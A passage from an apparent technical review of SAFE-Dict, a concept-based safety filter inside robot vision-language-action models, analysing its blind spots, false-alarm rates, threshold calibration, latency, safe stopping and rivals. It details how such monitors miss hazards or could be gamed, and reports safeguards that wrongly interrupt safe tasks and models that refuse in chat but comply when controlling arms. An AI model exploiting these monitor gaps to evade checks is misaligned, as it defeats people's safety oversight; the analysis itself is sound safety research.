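Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter covers only risks that people can reasonably anticipate and include in the dictionary, and that it may miss new hazards or rare cases. The prompt that collects the entries allows objects, materials and states such as "lit stove", but does not provide for actions like throwing, pouring or handing over. "Hand the knife to the child" and "take the knife from the child" would therefore lead to the same two entries, "knife" and "child".

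If the dictionary has no direction for a hazard, the score depends on how much the hazard overlaps with the directions it does have. In 4,096 dimensions, two arbitrary directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If the dictionary had 40 harmful concepts with an average weight of 0.6, and each overlapped by 1/64 with a hazard of strength 1, the score would rise by less than 0.4, too little to trigger the filter. Even if something else triggered it, the filter would leave nearly all of the hazard in place, because it subtracts only along the dictionary's directions.

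Real hazards often resemble known ones, so the filter can still catch some that are missing from its dictionary. In the invented scene used to explain the trigger score, gasoline and a stove scored about 0.95. Suppose the can holds diesel instead, and the dictionary has no entry for it. If the cosine between the diesel and gasoline directions is 0.9, the score is about 0.87 and the filter still fires. At a cosine of 0.8, the score drops to about 0.79, which is too low to trigger the filter. Nobody knows how similar such pairs are in OpenVLA.

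A monitor with a much larger dictionary could still miss dangers. MIND's dictionary for OpenVLA might contain a direction for diesel, but the monitor wouldn't use it unless diesel were on the list of concepts that Ahmed and colleagues fix in advance.

The best evidence on unfamiliar hazards comes from a transfer test. Wen and colleagues built a dictionary from one benchmark and used it on another without rebuilding it or changing the filter's settings.

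| Source of the dictionary | Attack success on Libero-Harm | Task success on IS-Bench | Safe success on IS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | 73.4% | 66.5% | 27.3% |
| The same benchmark | 10.9% | 59.2% | 72.5% |
| The other benchmark | 27.6% | 56.8% | 63.4% |

On Libero-Harm, attacks succeeded 73.4% of the time without a dictionary, 10.9% with Libero-Harm's own dictionary and 27.6% with the one from IS-Bench. The IS-Bench dictionary therefore achieved about 73% of the reduction that Libero-Harm's own did, but let through two and a half times as many dangerous tasks. It may cover about 73% of the hazards as well as Libero-Harm's own dictionary does and have no effect on the rest, which would give a success rate of about 27.8% (0.73 × 10.9 + 0.27 × 73.4). It could also protect somewhat less well against all of them. Separate results for fire, poison and electrical hazards would help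 to distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to a user because, under the first explanation, some dangers have no protection at all.

Results on entirely new hazards would probably be worse than the 27.6%, because both benchmarks consist of household tasks and include dangers around hot stoves. A fairer test would apply a dictionary built from kitchen tasks to a workshop with solvents and power tools, or remove every fire-related concept from the dictionary and then test only fire hazards. The 10.9% is a best case because that dictionary came from the benchmark it was tested on.

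The test also used Qwen2.5-VL, a planning model, although Libero-Harm consists of tasks for a robot arm. Wen and colleagues don't appear to explain how the planner carried out these tasks. They report no transfer result for OpenVLA or π0.5, so an actual robot model could lose more or less protection than Qwen2.5-VL did.

The results in the other direction are hard to use. With the dictionary from Libero-Harm, safe success on IS-Bench is higher than task success, the same contradiction as in the main IS-Bench results. If the task success figures are right, the unfamiliar dictionary lowered task success by 9.7 points instead of 7.3, but the change in safety is still unclear.

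### What the generalisation bound assumes

Written out, the bound that Wen and colleagues give for the filter's error in new situations is

R_test ≤ R_ideal + Lε_c + O(√(M/n)).

The terms stand for the error of an ideal filter (R_ideal) and the errors from wrongly estimated coefficients (ε_c) and from having only n sentences for M concepts. L limits how much the correct safety decision can change when the coefficients change slightly.

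The proof relies on "concept sufficiency", the assumption that there is a function g* with

f*(h) = g*(c),

where f* is the correct decision for the hidden state h and c is the list of concept coefficients. Suppose a can of water and a can of acid produce the same coefficients, because the dictionary has no direction for acid. The function g* receives the same list in both cases and has to return the same decision. But the correct decisions differ, so no such function exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

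The assumption therefore includes the claim that the concepts cover every danger. One could drop the assumption and count the missed dangers as part of R_ideal, but the theorem sets no upper limit on R_ideal, so the bound would no longer limit the number of misses.

Even a complete list of objects would not be enough, because the coefficients for "knife" and "child" could be the same whether the robot hands the child the knife or takes it away. The proof also requires g* to change gradually with the coefficients. A danger rating can do this, but a yes-or-no decision has to switch abruptly at some point. Bounds of this kind also normally assume that new cases resemble the samples, but here the samples are sentences written by a language model and the new cases are scenes in front of a robot.

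### Does the score respond?

Some dangers don't involve a dangerous object. SAFE-Dict's prompt gives a water glass a harm weight of 0.10. With a coefficient of 0.9, the glass adds 0.09 to the score, far below the threshold of 0.85, whether the robot puts it down gently or slams it onto a plate. The formula has no term for speed or force, and OpenVLA receives no force-sensor data, so it could detect excessive force only from camera images.

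Chen and colleagues mention throwing away a wallet or a ring. A wallet and a bin are both harmless, and the harm comes from putting one in the other. For this reason, HazardArena treats no object as dangerous in itself, whereas SAFE-Dict gives each concept a fixed weight. Raising the weight of "wallet" would catch this case but could also trigger the filter when someone asks the robot to fetch their wallet.

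A slipping grip doesn't change which objects are present either. MIND's features for grasping address that problem, though they also miss some cases. A misjudged distance is harder for both methods to catch. If the policy represents the edge of the table as two centimetres further away than it is, the hidden state contains the wrong distance, and a filter that reads only the hidden state has no correct distance to compare it with.

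A person who steps in front of the arm may not raise the score enough to trigger the filter, because "person" would presumably have a low weight. A child might trigger it, since Wen and colleagues count "child" among the harmful concepts. The filter would then remove 60% of the "child" component from the hidden state. If the policy had learned to slow down near children, this could weaken the signal that makes it do so, and the robot might move less carefully after the filter detected the child.

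The usual benchmarks would reveal few of these misses. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) found many violations during simulated tasks that the standard success measures don't report. For example, a robot that knocks over a glass and then puts the bowl on the plate still counts as a success. Someone who knows how the filter works could also try to keep the score low, and Wen and colleagues report no test of this.

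### What the proposed remedies would fix

Wen and colleagues suggest extending the filter's coverage by expanding the dictionary over time, discovering new concepts while the robot is in use, and having people update the list. They rely on safeguards elsewhere in the robot to handle unstable control, perception errors and unexpected contact.

Adding entries to the dictionary would help with hazards like diesel, as long as the policy represents those hazards and someone thinks to include them. Doubling the dictionary produced only a small gain on BadRobot, but the smaller dictionary may already have covered most of that benchmark's hazards, so the result doesn't show how much adding concepts would help with a new hazard.

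Automatic methods, such as training a sparse autoencoder on the robot's recorded hidden states, could find directions that nobody thought of. But a new direction would have no harm weight, so it would add nothing to the score until someone determined that it was dangerous. The filter could also check for an unusually large remainder, the part of the hidden state that the dictionary doesn't explain. This would indicate that something unfamiliar is present, but not whether it is dangerous, since a new brand of cereal and a can of acid might both produce a large remainder.

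People can supply both the name and the weight. After a near miss with diesel, an operator could have a language model write 40 sentences about it, and OpenVLA would process them in about seven seconds. This makes updates faster than retraining the policy. But the operator has to learn about the hazard first, and if that happens through an accident, the update comes too late to prevent the injury.

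None of these updates would make the policy represent a label that it ignores. That would probably require training the policy further. The updates also wouldn't help with the wallet in the bin as long as the score only adds up single concepts. A builder could add a weight for each pair of concepts, such as "wallet" with "bin" or "gasoline" with "lit stove". With 128 concepts there are 8,128 pairs, which a language model could rate in advance. But the pair "knife" and "child" would still have the same weight whichever way the knife is moving.

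## How often would it interrupt safe work?

Wen and colleagues report how many harmless tasks a robot completes while SAFE-Dict is running, but not in how many of them the filter fires. The success rate doesn't show this, because a robot may finish its task despite an unnecessary intervention. With the filter on, OpenVLA failed about 3.6% of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed. If every false alarm made the task fail, the filter fired in about 3.6% of those episodes. If only one in ten false alarms did, it fired in about 36%, and if one in 28 did, it could have fired in all of them. The 3.6% figure is itself uncertain, because the success rates with and without the filter have margins of error of about two points.

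Some of the damage would also be hard to notice, because SAFE-Dict weakens concepts without stopping the robot. If the gripper then closes beside the mug, the episode looks like one of the 21% of harmless tasks that OpenVLA fails anyway. If the robot puts the mug down too hard but in the right place, the episode counts as a success. Wen and colleagues could calculate the missing rate by counting the harmless episodes in which the trigger score exceeded 0.85, since the filter computes that score at every step.

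### Same objects, different risk

One of the published example sentences for the concept "gasoline" is "Move the gasoline can away from the heater for safety." A dangerous instruction might be to put the can next to the heater. Both involve the same two objects, and the trigger score only adds up how strongly each harmful concept is present. If the heater had the same invented values as the stove in the earlier example, both instructions would score about 0.95, so the filter would fire both times. Weakening "gasoline" in the safe case might even make the robot leave the can beside the heater.

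A different threshold wouldn't help. At 0.96, the filter would flag neither instruction. If safe and dangerous requests about the same objects receive the same scores, the filter flags the same share of each at any threshold.

The two cases can be separated only if the relation between the objects changes the coefficients. It could, because the last layer also carries information about the coming movement, but the way Wen and colleagues build the dictionary makes this less likely. All of their published gasoline sentences describe ordinary or careful handling, such as keeping the can upright. A direction learned from these sentences should therefore have a high coefficient during safe handling, when an alarm would be false. One of the sentences for "toxic" describes putting a warning sign on a laboratory door, so a robot that hangs up the sign might also trigger the filter.

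Wen and colleagues came close to measuring this problem with a check that weakened one concept at a time. In the harmless tasks they used, the concept was either absent or "not safety-critical". The paper gives one figure for both kinds of task, but safe work with gasoline is the difficult case and needs its own figure.

*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem in detectors that read a planner's written steps. For each of 50 tasks, it compared a safe and an unsafe plan with the same starting image and instruction. Each step of an unsafe plan looks safe on its own, but the steps are dangerous together, as when a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside it. The best detector was PlanGuard-2B, the paper's own two-billion-parameter model, trained to judge whole plans. The counts in the table were calculated from its published accuracy and F1 scores.

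| How PlanGuard-2B judged the plans | Unsafe plans flagged, of 50 | Safe plans flagged, of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 30 | 24 | 56% |
| Whole plan at once | 44 | 27 | 67% |

When the detector judged each step separately, it flagged safe plans almost as often as unsafe ones. When it read the whole plan, it found more dangers but still flagged more than half of the safe plans. The plans came in pairs that experts had selected to be challenging, so they are harder to judge than everyday work. On the main test set, the detector was right 87% of the time.

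### Adding relations to the score

A builder could add a concept such as "approaching a heat source". But in SAFE-Dict's formula, a concept for moving away from heat could not offset gasoline's contribution, because no harm weight is negative. A negative weight alone wouldn't solve this, because approaching and retreating may be opposite ends of one direction, with coefficients such as 0.8 and −0.8, and the formula ignores the sign.

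The score would therefore have to use the signed coefficient for approaching heat, and the builder would need to know which sign means moving towards the heat. A difference of averages like DACO's would show this. Suppose the weight of gasoline is lowered to 0.4, so that gasoline and the heater together contribute 0.51, and approaching heat has a weight of 0.6. The score is then 0.51 + 0.48 = 0.99 when the can moves towards the heater and 0.51 − 0.48 = 0.03 when it moves away.

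This would cause the filter to miss other dangers, since a robot carrying the can away from the heater and towards a child would also get the lower score. It's also unclear whether the policy represents the relation in a usable form. MIND found features for movements such as "arm going down next", but whether such a movement brings the arm closer to a heater depends on the layout of the kitchen.

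Weights for pairs of concepts could help with missed dangers and would also avoid some false alarms. If "gasoline" has a low weight alone and a high weight only with "heater", the filter can ignore gasoline in an empty garage. The filter would need a separate weight for each direction of movement to distinguish the two instructions about the heater. That would double the number of pair weights to 16,256, more than people could reasonably check.

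Another option is to use the filter as a first stage and have a slower model check each alarm. That model could use the instruction and the image to assess what the robot is about to do with the can. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed such checks in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. Safety models that need a single call per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per episode. Three systems that rely on larger language models for some or all of their reasoning took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

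At six actions a second, OpenVLA would produce up to four actions during the faster kind of check, so the robot would have to pause or continue unprotected. The slower model may also have no plan to read, because OpenVLA outputs only its next movement. Like the filter, the slower model can also raise false alarms. PlanGuard-2B, for example, raised 27 on 50 safe plans.

### Tests with harmless requests

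Wang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of unnecessary refusals. They gave a simulated robot 300 safe household tasks, with GPT-4o as the planner, and counted how many tasks each safeguard wrongly interrupted and how many the robot completed.

| Safeguard | What it checks | False alarms | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.77% |
| AgentSpec | Each action, using fixed rules | 3.36% | 63.76% |
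| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan and the camera image | 11.71% | 57.86% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan | 21.67% | 53.00% |
| EMBGuard | The plan and the camera image | 19.40% | 50.50% |
| EMBGuard | The plan | 31.10% | 45.82% |
| RoboSafe | Each action, using a language model | 91.00% | 11.33% |

Most of these safeguards end the task when they fire, so completion here falls roughly as false alarms rise. RoboSafe can instead propose a corrected action. It intervened in all but 27 of the 300 tasks, yet the robot completed 34, so at least seven succeeded despite a false alarm. SAFE-Dict also lets the robot continue, so its success rate could include many more such tasks.

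RoboSafe was also the best at preventing harm under attack, so attack success alone is not enough to judge a safeguard. Adding the camera image reduced false alarms for both Llama Guard and EMBGuard, but let more attacks through. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the image mostly shows harmless household objects, which push the model towards answering "safe". The same could happen in a hidden state that combines image and instruction.

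*When Robots Say No* (2025) introduces a simulation for studying when and how a robot should refuse unsafe commands, but according to *CATWAY* (2026), the simulation uses numbers instead of language. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether robots hold back when a task is unsafe, impossible or ambiguous, so it mainly tests for too little caution.

Planners without a filter are often not cautious enough. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), language models refused 72% of requests in text but only 18% in 612 trials where they controlled the position of a real robot's hand. If planners rarely refuse even these requests, the added safeguard would probably cause most interruptions of safe work. None of these tests appears to measure false alarms from a concept filter inside a vision-language-action model.

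### From a percentage to daily use

A false-alarm rate of a few percent may sound low, but dangerous requests are presumably rare in an ordinary home. As an illustration, suppose 1 task in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 3% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 tasks, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 2,997 of the 99,900 safe ones. The share of alarms that are right is

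90 / (90 + 2,997) ≈ 2.9%,

or about 1 in 34. In a test where half the tasks are dangerous, 97% of the same filter's alarms would be right. A household that gives its robot 20 tasks a day would have about four false alarms a week and one dangerous request every 50 days.

A second check by another model improves these odds. If it confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 20% of the false ones, 81 correct and about 600 false alarms remain, so about 1 in 8 is correct. If it performs only as well as PlanGuard-2B did on the matched plans, about 1 in 21 is correct.

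For half of its alarms to be right without a second check, the filter could flag only about 0.09% of safe tasks. Even 3,000 safe episodes without a false alarm would only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. MIND's 0% false-alarm rate on the real robot's cup task comes from eight successful attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 31% at the same confidence level.

It also matters whether a rate refers to steps or episodes. Suppose a filter has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at each step, an episode has 200 steps, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

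1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

Consecutive camera images look almost the same, so false alarms tend to come in bursts rather than independently. If a burst lasts ten steps on average, the same rate per step produces a false alarm in only about 2% of episodes. That share could be as low as 0.1%, if the filter is wrong at either every step of an episode or none, and as high as 20%, if no episode contains more than one false alarm.

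The number of checks also depends on the policy. In *FailureSpot* (2026), π0 executes five actions before it plans again, so 200 actions require only 40 checks. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across those checks is about 4%, but each false alarm can affect five actions.

A filter can avoid isolated false alarms by waiting for several high scores in a row before it interrupts. If errors at different steps were independent, three in a row would almost never occur. Waiting helps much less when errors come in bursts. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next step, 81% of bursts last at least three steps, so requiring three high scores in a row lowers the share of affected episodes only from about 2% to 1.6%. It also delays every correct alarm by two steps, or a third of a second for OpenVLA. MIND waits for three frames, while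 SAFE-Dict acts on a single step.

### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, a builder can test many values by running the filter on safe and dangerous episodes. Each value gives a false-alarm rate and a share of dangers caught, and plotting these pairs gives a trade-off curve. Wen and colleagues drew a similar curve, but with task success in place of the false-alarm rate.

Where to stop on the curve depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that an alarm is right, an intervention is worthwhile when

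p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (cost of an interruption).

When 1 alarm in 34 is correct, interrupting the robot is justified only if the harm prevented is more than 33 times as bad as a needless interruption. Preventing a fire easily justifies a short pause, but preventing a broken glass may not. *CATWAY* notes that existing gates for robots don't base their thresholds on how bad the errors would be. It also distinguishes between carrying out an instruction, refusing it and asking. A question such as "Should I move the can away from the heater?" would disrupt the user far less than a refusal. SAFE-Dict's score can't be used directly in the formula for weighing harm against interruption, because it isn't a probability.

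Builders of failure detectors often have few recorded failures, so they set the threshold using successful episodes alone. The usual method is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, one records the highest score in each of n successful episodes and sorts these values from lowest to highest. The threshold δ is the value at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the false-alarm rate the builder will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new successful episode with scores s_t, this guarantees

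P(s_t > δ at any step t) ≤ α.

A new episode's highest score is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the highest scores of the recorded episodes. With 39 recorded episodes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 38th-lowest of their scores. A new episode exceeds it only by ranking 39th or 40th among the 40, which has a probability of 2/40, or 5%.

By the same formula, the method needs at least 19 successful episodes to guarantee a rate of 5%, and 999 to guarantee 0.1%. With eight, as in MIND's tests on the real robot, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 11%.

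Leaving out the correction for the new episode can weaken the guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the recorded quantile without this correction, and therefore calls its error level approximate. With 20 episodes and α = 5%, the omission could mean choosing the 19th value instead of the 20th, which raises the possible false-alarm rate from 4.8% to 9.5%. The calibration episodes must also be separate from the detector's training data, as in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), because the detector's scores may be unusually low on episodes it was trained on.

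The changing threshold in *SAFE* comes from a version of this method for whole curves of scores. It has the form

δ_t = μ_t + h_t,

where μ_t is the average score of successful episodes at step t and h_t is an added margin. The method sets the margin for the whole episode at once, so the guarantee still covers all steps together. Setting a separate 5% threshold at every step would give no such protection, because the chances of error would add up as in the 200-step example. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) points out that its guarantee doesn't apply to thresholds of this simpler kind. Its detector also requires two signals to exceed their thresholds before it raises an alarm. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can't exceed 5%, whereas a detector that responds to either signal could reach 10%.

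The same procedure would work for SAFE-Dict, with safe episodes instead of successful ones. The builder would record the scores with the filter's interventions turned off. Turning them off doesn't distort the result, because the filter leaves the hidden state unchanged until the score first crosses the threshold.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a filter with a threshold too high to ever be reached would satisfy it while missing every danger. The guarantee also applies to the average over all safe tasks. If a tenth of those tasks involve hazardous objects, a filter could interrupt half of these and none of the others, and still meet a 5% limit. Someone who often needs the robot to handle gasoline or bleach would then have about half of those safe tasks interrupted.

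### A new kitchen, robot or model

Conformal prediction assumes that calibration episodes and new episodes are exchangeable, meaning that their scores give no clue to which group an episode came from. A new kitchen can break this assumption. For example, a bottle of bleach that is always in the camera's view may raise the score in every episode. Suppose the highest score in each safe episode follows a bell curve, and the threshold is set so that 5% of safe episodes cause false alarms. If the new kitchen raises all scores by one standard deviation of that curve, the false alarm rate rises to about 26%.

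New tasks can cause the same problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrates its detector on familiar tasks and applies it to new ones, where the assumption holds only approximately. Successful episodes scored similarly in both groups, which suggests the threshold transfers well between those tasks. This is weaker evidence for a filter based on objects, because its score may change whenever a different object is in view.

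Calibrating with altered scenes and instructions, as Rajaprakash and colleagues do, helps with changes the builder anticipated. But if the altered scenes score higher, the threshold rises and the filter misses more dangers in the familiar kitchen.

A new robot or camera can change the hidden states even if the kitchen stays the same, so the builder needs new calibration episodes. For a new version of the model, the builder also has to recompute the dictionary before setting the threshold, because training can change both the scale of the hidden states and the directions that represent the concepts. The calibration formula takes only about a millisecond to compute, according to *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026). Most of the work is recording enough episodes and checking that they were safe.

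An operator can look for such changes by reviewing a sample of the robot's work. If a filter calibrated to fire in 5% of safe episodes fires in 12 out of 100, the threshold probably no longer fits, because chance alone would produce a result that high less than 1% of the time. Checking SAFE-Dict this way would require logging every intervention.

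## Could a robot rely on such a filter?

A filter with few misses and few false alarms can still be unreliable. It may flag an action after the robot has already moved, or the stop it triggers may hurt someone. Updating the model may make the filter's dictionary outdated, and a scene that the policy misreads may mislead the filter too. Average success rates are a poor measure of these problems.

### Finishing within a control step

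A filter and everything else the robot computes have to finish within one control step, the time between two commands to the robot. A step lasts about 167 milliseconds for OpenVLA at six actions a second, and 50 milliseconds for a simulated arm that receives 20 commands a second.

Reading a model's internal activity takes little time. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, built a collision filter that reads π0.5's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly one part of the input influences another. This took 0.8 milliseconds. SAFE-Dict reads a vector that the network has already computed, so the reading should take no longer. No timing has been published for decomposing that vector into concepts, but if it took 5 milliseconds for each of OpenVLA's seven action tokens, it would add 35 milliseconds to a 167-millisecond step.

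The times vary widely between two other safeguards. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) corrects a movement after the policy has computed it, and *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) simulates each movement before the robot carries it out.

| Safeguard | Average time | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, reading attention | 0.8 ms | 50 ms |
| Park and colleagues, rest of the filter | 49.3 ms | 50 ms |
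| Hu and colleagues, correcting the movement | 0.356 ms | 50 ms |
| Bolla, when the planned movement is safe | 300–400 ms | 250 ms |
| Bolla, when it is unsafe | 5,000–8,000 ms | 250 ms |

These times are averages, but a robot that relies on a filter has to be designed for the longest time the filter can take. Park and colleagues' filter averages 49.3 milliseconds against a limit of 50, so it probably exceeds the limit in many steps. The policy, π0.5, also takes 243 milliseconds to compute eight actions, or about 30 per action. Running the policy and filter one after the other would take about 80 milliseconds per action, so Park and colleagues put them on separate graphics cards. Bolla's simulation is slowest when it finds a danger, which is when a delay is most harmful.

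A builder also has to decide what happens when the filter is late. Sending the unchecked command leaves the robot unprotected, while sending no command effectively stops it. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 2.5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds and 50 centimetres in a second.

### Reaching a safe state

An arm bolted to a factory floor can usually brake and switch off safely, but a household robot carrying a pan of hot oil may not be able to. If the alarm cuts the power and the gripper needs power to hold on, the pan falls. If the arm freezes while the pan is tilted, the oil keeps running out.

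Stopping safely is even harder for a two-legged robot, because it stays upright by constantly shifting its weight. If its joints freeze or lose power in mid-step, it falls, perhaps onto the child whose presence set off the alarm. The machine safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting the power at once, braking before cutting it, and stopping with the power on. None of these would make a robot in mid-step safe, because it would first have to put its foot down or lower itself to the floor, using a controller that keeps working if the policy fails.

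Neither concept-based method provides such a movement. SAFE-Dict leaves the next movement to the policy, and Ahmed and colleagues write that MIND has no way to recover from a failure.

A filter could instead draw another movement from the policy, since π0.5 starts from random noise and can produce a different one each time. Bolla tested this under ideal conditions, using an exact copy of the simulator to predict each movement's effects. A movement counted as unsafe if, for example, it pushed an uninvolved object more than 5 millimetres, caused a contact force above 200 newtons or tilted a carried object too far. When the first movement was unsafe, the filter compared 15 others. If all were unsafe, it also tried lifting the hand, straight up or away from the nearest object.

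On the long LIBERO-10 tasks, the full filter raised the share of episodes without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%. But in about 44% of the decisions where the first movement was unsafe, even 64 attempts produced no safe one. Trying only the two lifting movements whenever the first movement was unsafe came within 3.5 percentage points of the full filter, so they mattered more than the choice between candidates. Lifting is suitable when the robot's hand is about to knock over a bowl, but lifting quickly could spill a pan of oil.

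Bolla also found that recognising danger is much easier than choosing a safer movement. Small networks trained to predict violations reached an AUROC of up to 0.864 across all situations, but a network that never saw the proposed movement did just as well. The networks that did see it scored only 0.55 to 0.56, close to guessing, when they had to rank the movements available at a single moment. A high trigger score in SAFE-Dict could likewise indicate danger correctly without showing which movement would reduce it.

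Another option is to return the arm to an earlier position. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the arm's joint positions whenever the predicted risk is low. When the risk rises, the arm moves back to one of these positions along a path checked for collisions, and the policy tries again. With OpenVLA-OFT, the rate of hazards such as collisions and uncontrolled arm movements fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success stayed at about 68%. However, the predictor may wrongly rate a stored position as safe, and moving the arm back cannot undo effects such as spilled oil.

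### Updating the model

Fine-tuning can move the concept directions, which makes a dictionary learned beforehand unreliable. If it rotated the gasoline direction by 37 degrees, the cosine between the old and new directions would be 0.8, and the trigger score would be too low for the filter to activate, as in the earlier diesel example.

Even if another concept triggered the filter, the filter would remove too little of the gasoline component. It would measure only 80% of that component and subtract 60% of the measured amount along the old direction. Only 80% of this subtraction lies along the new direction, so the gasoline component would shrink by 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 38%, instead of 60%.

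SAFE-Dict's algorithm would not detect the change, but a builder could by running the original sentences through the updated model and comparing the new directions with the old ones. Testing the rebuilt filter would take much longer, because the earlier results apply to a different combination of model and dictionary.

It is not known how far fine-tuning moves the directions in practice. Wen and colleagues don't appear to have tested an old dictionary on an updated model. A simple test would be to take the dictionary that Ahmed and colleagues trained for one OpenVLA checkpoint and apply it to another checkpoint.

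A robot owner who uses a hosted model may not know when the provider updates it. The owner would need the provider to keep the model fixed until someone has tested the filter on the new version. Safeguards that examine only the final movement are less sensitive to updates. Park and colleagues' filter falls in between. It depends on one part of π0.5, but they found that part using only four episodes and could repeat the search after an update.

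### Misreading the same scene

If glare on a label makes the policy represent bleach as water, SAFE-Dict receives the same wrong representation. Two safeguards that make the same mistake protect much less than one would expect from their separate error rates.

Suppose the policy misreads 5% of dangerous scenes, and the filter misses 5% of dangers for unrelated reasons. If the errors are independent, both occur in 0.25% of dangerous scenes. Now suppose that one in five of the policy's misreadings also blinds the filter. The combined rate becomes

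0.05 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1.2%,

almost five times as high. Testing each part separately wouldn't reveal this.

The attention filter can also share the policy's mistakes. It treats the object the policy is heading for as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If the policy reaches for the bleach instead of the water, the filter stops treating the bleach as an obstacle and helps the hand reach it without a collision.

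A separate perception system removes some shared errors but adds its own. Bolla replaced the exact object positions with estimates from images. For objects the robot was meant to leave alone, the estimates were typically 0.56 millimetres off, but one in ten was off by 3.4 millimetres or more. Errors were larger for the objects being handled. In a quarter of decisions, the errors made it look as if a limit had already been broken, so the filter could not respond to new violations. Occasional large errors can therefore disable the filter even when the typical error is small.

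### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a filter misses a share p of dangerous episodes. The chance of n independent episodes without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that still fits such a result at 95% confidence, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. If a filter catches all 300 dangers in a test, the result supports only the claim that it misses fewer than 1%. With a single miss, the same claim would require about 474 trials.

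The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 episodes consist of ten tasks with 30 starting positions each. If the dictionary lacks a direction for one hazard, the filter may miss it from all 30 positions. The test then amounts to ten trials rather than 300, and supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 26%. The result also applies only to dangers like those in the test, so kitchen trials without a miss would not establish a miss rate for a workshop.

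Safety standards for machines require much more. ISO 13849-1, which covers safety-related control systems, grades a safety function by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Performance level d requires that probability to be below one in a million. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, used this level as its default, and the 2025 edition specifies requirements for individual safety functions in more detail. A household robot would fall under other rules, but the level is still a useful benchmark.

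The earlier household example had one dangerous request every 50 days, or every 1,200 hours. If the robot carried out 7.8% of these, as OpenVLA did with SAFE-Dict on Libero-Harm, dangerous behaviour would occur about 65 times in a million hours. To reduce that to once in a million hours, the robot would have to carry out less than 0.12% of dangerous requests. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take at least 2,500 trials without a failure. Testing the hourly rate directly would take three million hours of operation without a failure, or 1,000 robots running day and night for 125 days.

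This comparison favours the filter, because the standard's figure mainly reflects faults such as a broken relay or processor. A filter that runs perfectly but has no direction for diesel isn't faulty in this sense, so meeting level d would not show that it recognises dangers. ISO 10218 also used to require, by default, a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. SAFE-Dict changes a vector inside the policy's computation, so one failed graphics card could disable both the policy and the filter.

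### Safeguards without a concept dictionary

Hu and colleagues' method, AEGIS, places a constraint layer after the policy. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model names the object most likely to get in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The method encloses this object and the robot's hand in ellipsoids and calculates the distance h between them. It then chooses the movement closest to the policy's own that satisfies

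rate of change of h ≥ −10h.

This works like a speed limit that drops as the hand gets closer. At 10 centimetres, the hand may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and at 1 centimetre, at up to 10 centimetres per second. A concept filter does not measure distance or speed.

In simulated tasks with obstacles, AEGIS raised π0.5's share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9%. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the ellipsoids fully enclose the real hand and obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to misidentified or badly located obstacles. Their method also leaves the rest of the arm unprotected. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a constraint layer that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm and follows a hazard as it moves.

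Park and colleagues use a similar constraint but update the obstacles' positions continually. They found that one of π0.5's attention heads (units that each compute their own pattern of attention) reliably follows the object the hand is approaching. When obstacles moved, their filter's collision rate averaged 27% across four task collections, compared with 71% for a simpler filter that located the obstacle only at the start. Their filter did worse than the simpler one in some scenes with stationary obstacles. On long tasks with an obstacle in the way, it collided in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14% for the simpler filter, which received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator.

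The attention filter tracks where objects are and which one the robot is about to reach, neither of which SAFE-Dict measures. But both of these collision filters would let a robot gently place gasoline on a lit stove. *SafeStage* (2026) points out that handling objects requires contact, and that many hazards come from the physical relations between objects rather than from collisions.

A vision-language checker that runs as a separate model can consider such relations. It could read the label on a can and compare several images to see whether the can is moving towards the stove. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes checkers that halt the robot or write new instructions for it, but their reasoning limits them to about one check a second. The risk predictor in SafeLoop, for example, uses a three-billion-parameter vision-language model. It receives three camera frames,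 the arm's joint readings and the proposed action, and predicts the probability of a hazard and the time left before it. Together with the return to stored positions, this predictor reduced hazard rates by 56 to 75% across the policies Lou and colleagues tested.

Safety training changes the policy itself. SafeVLA (2025), as the survey describes it, maximises the expected task reward while keeping the expected cost of unsafe behaviour within a budget:

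maximise E[reward], subject to E[cost] ≤ d.

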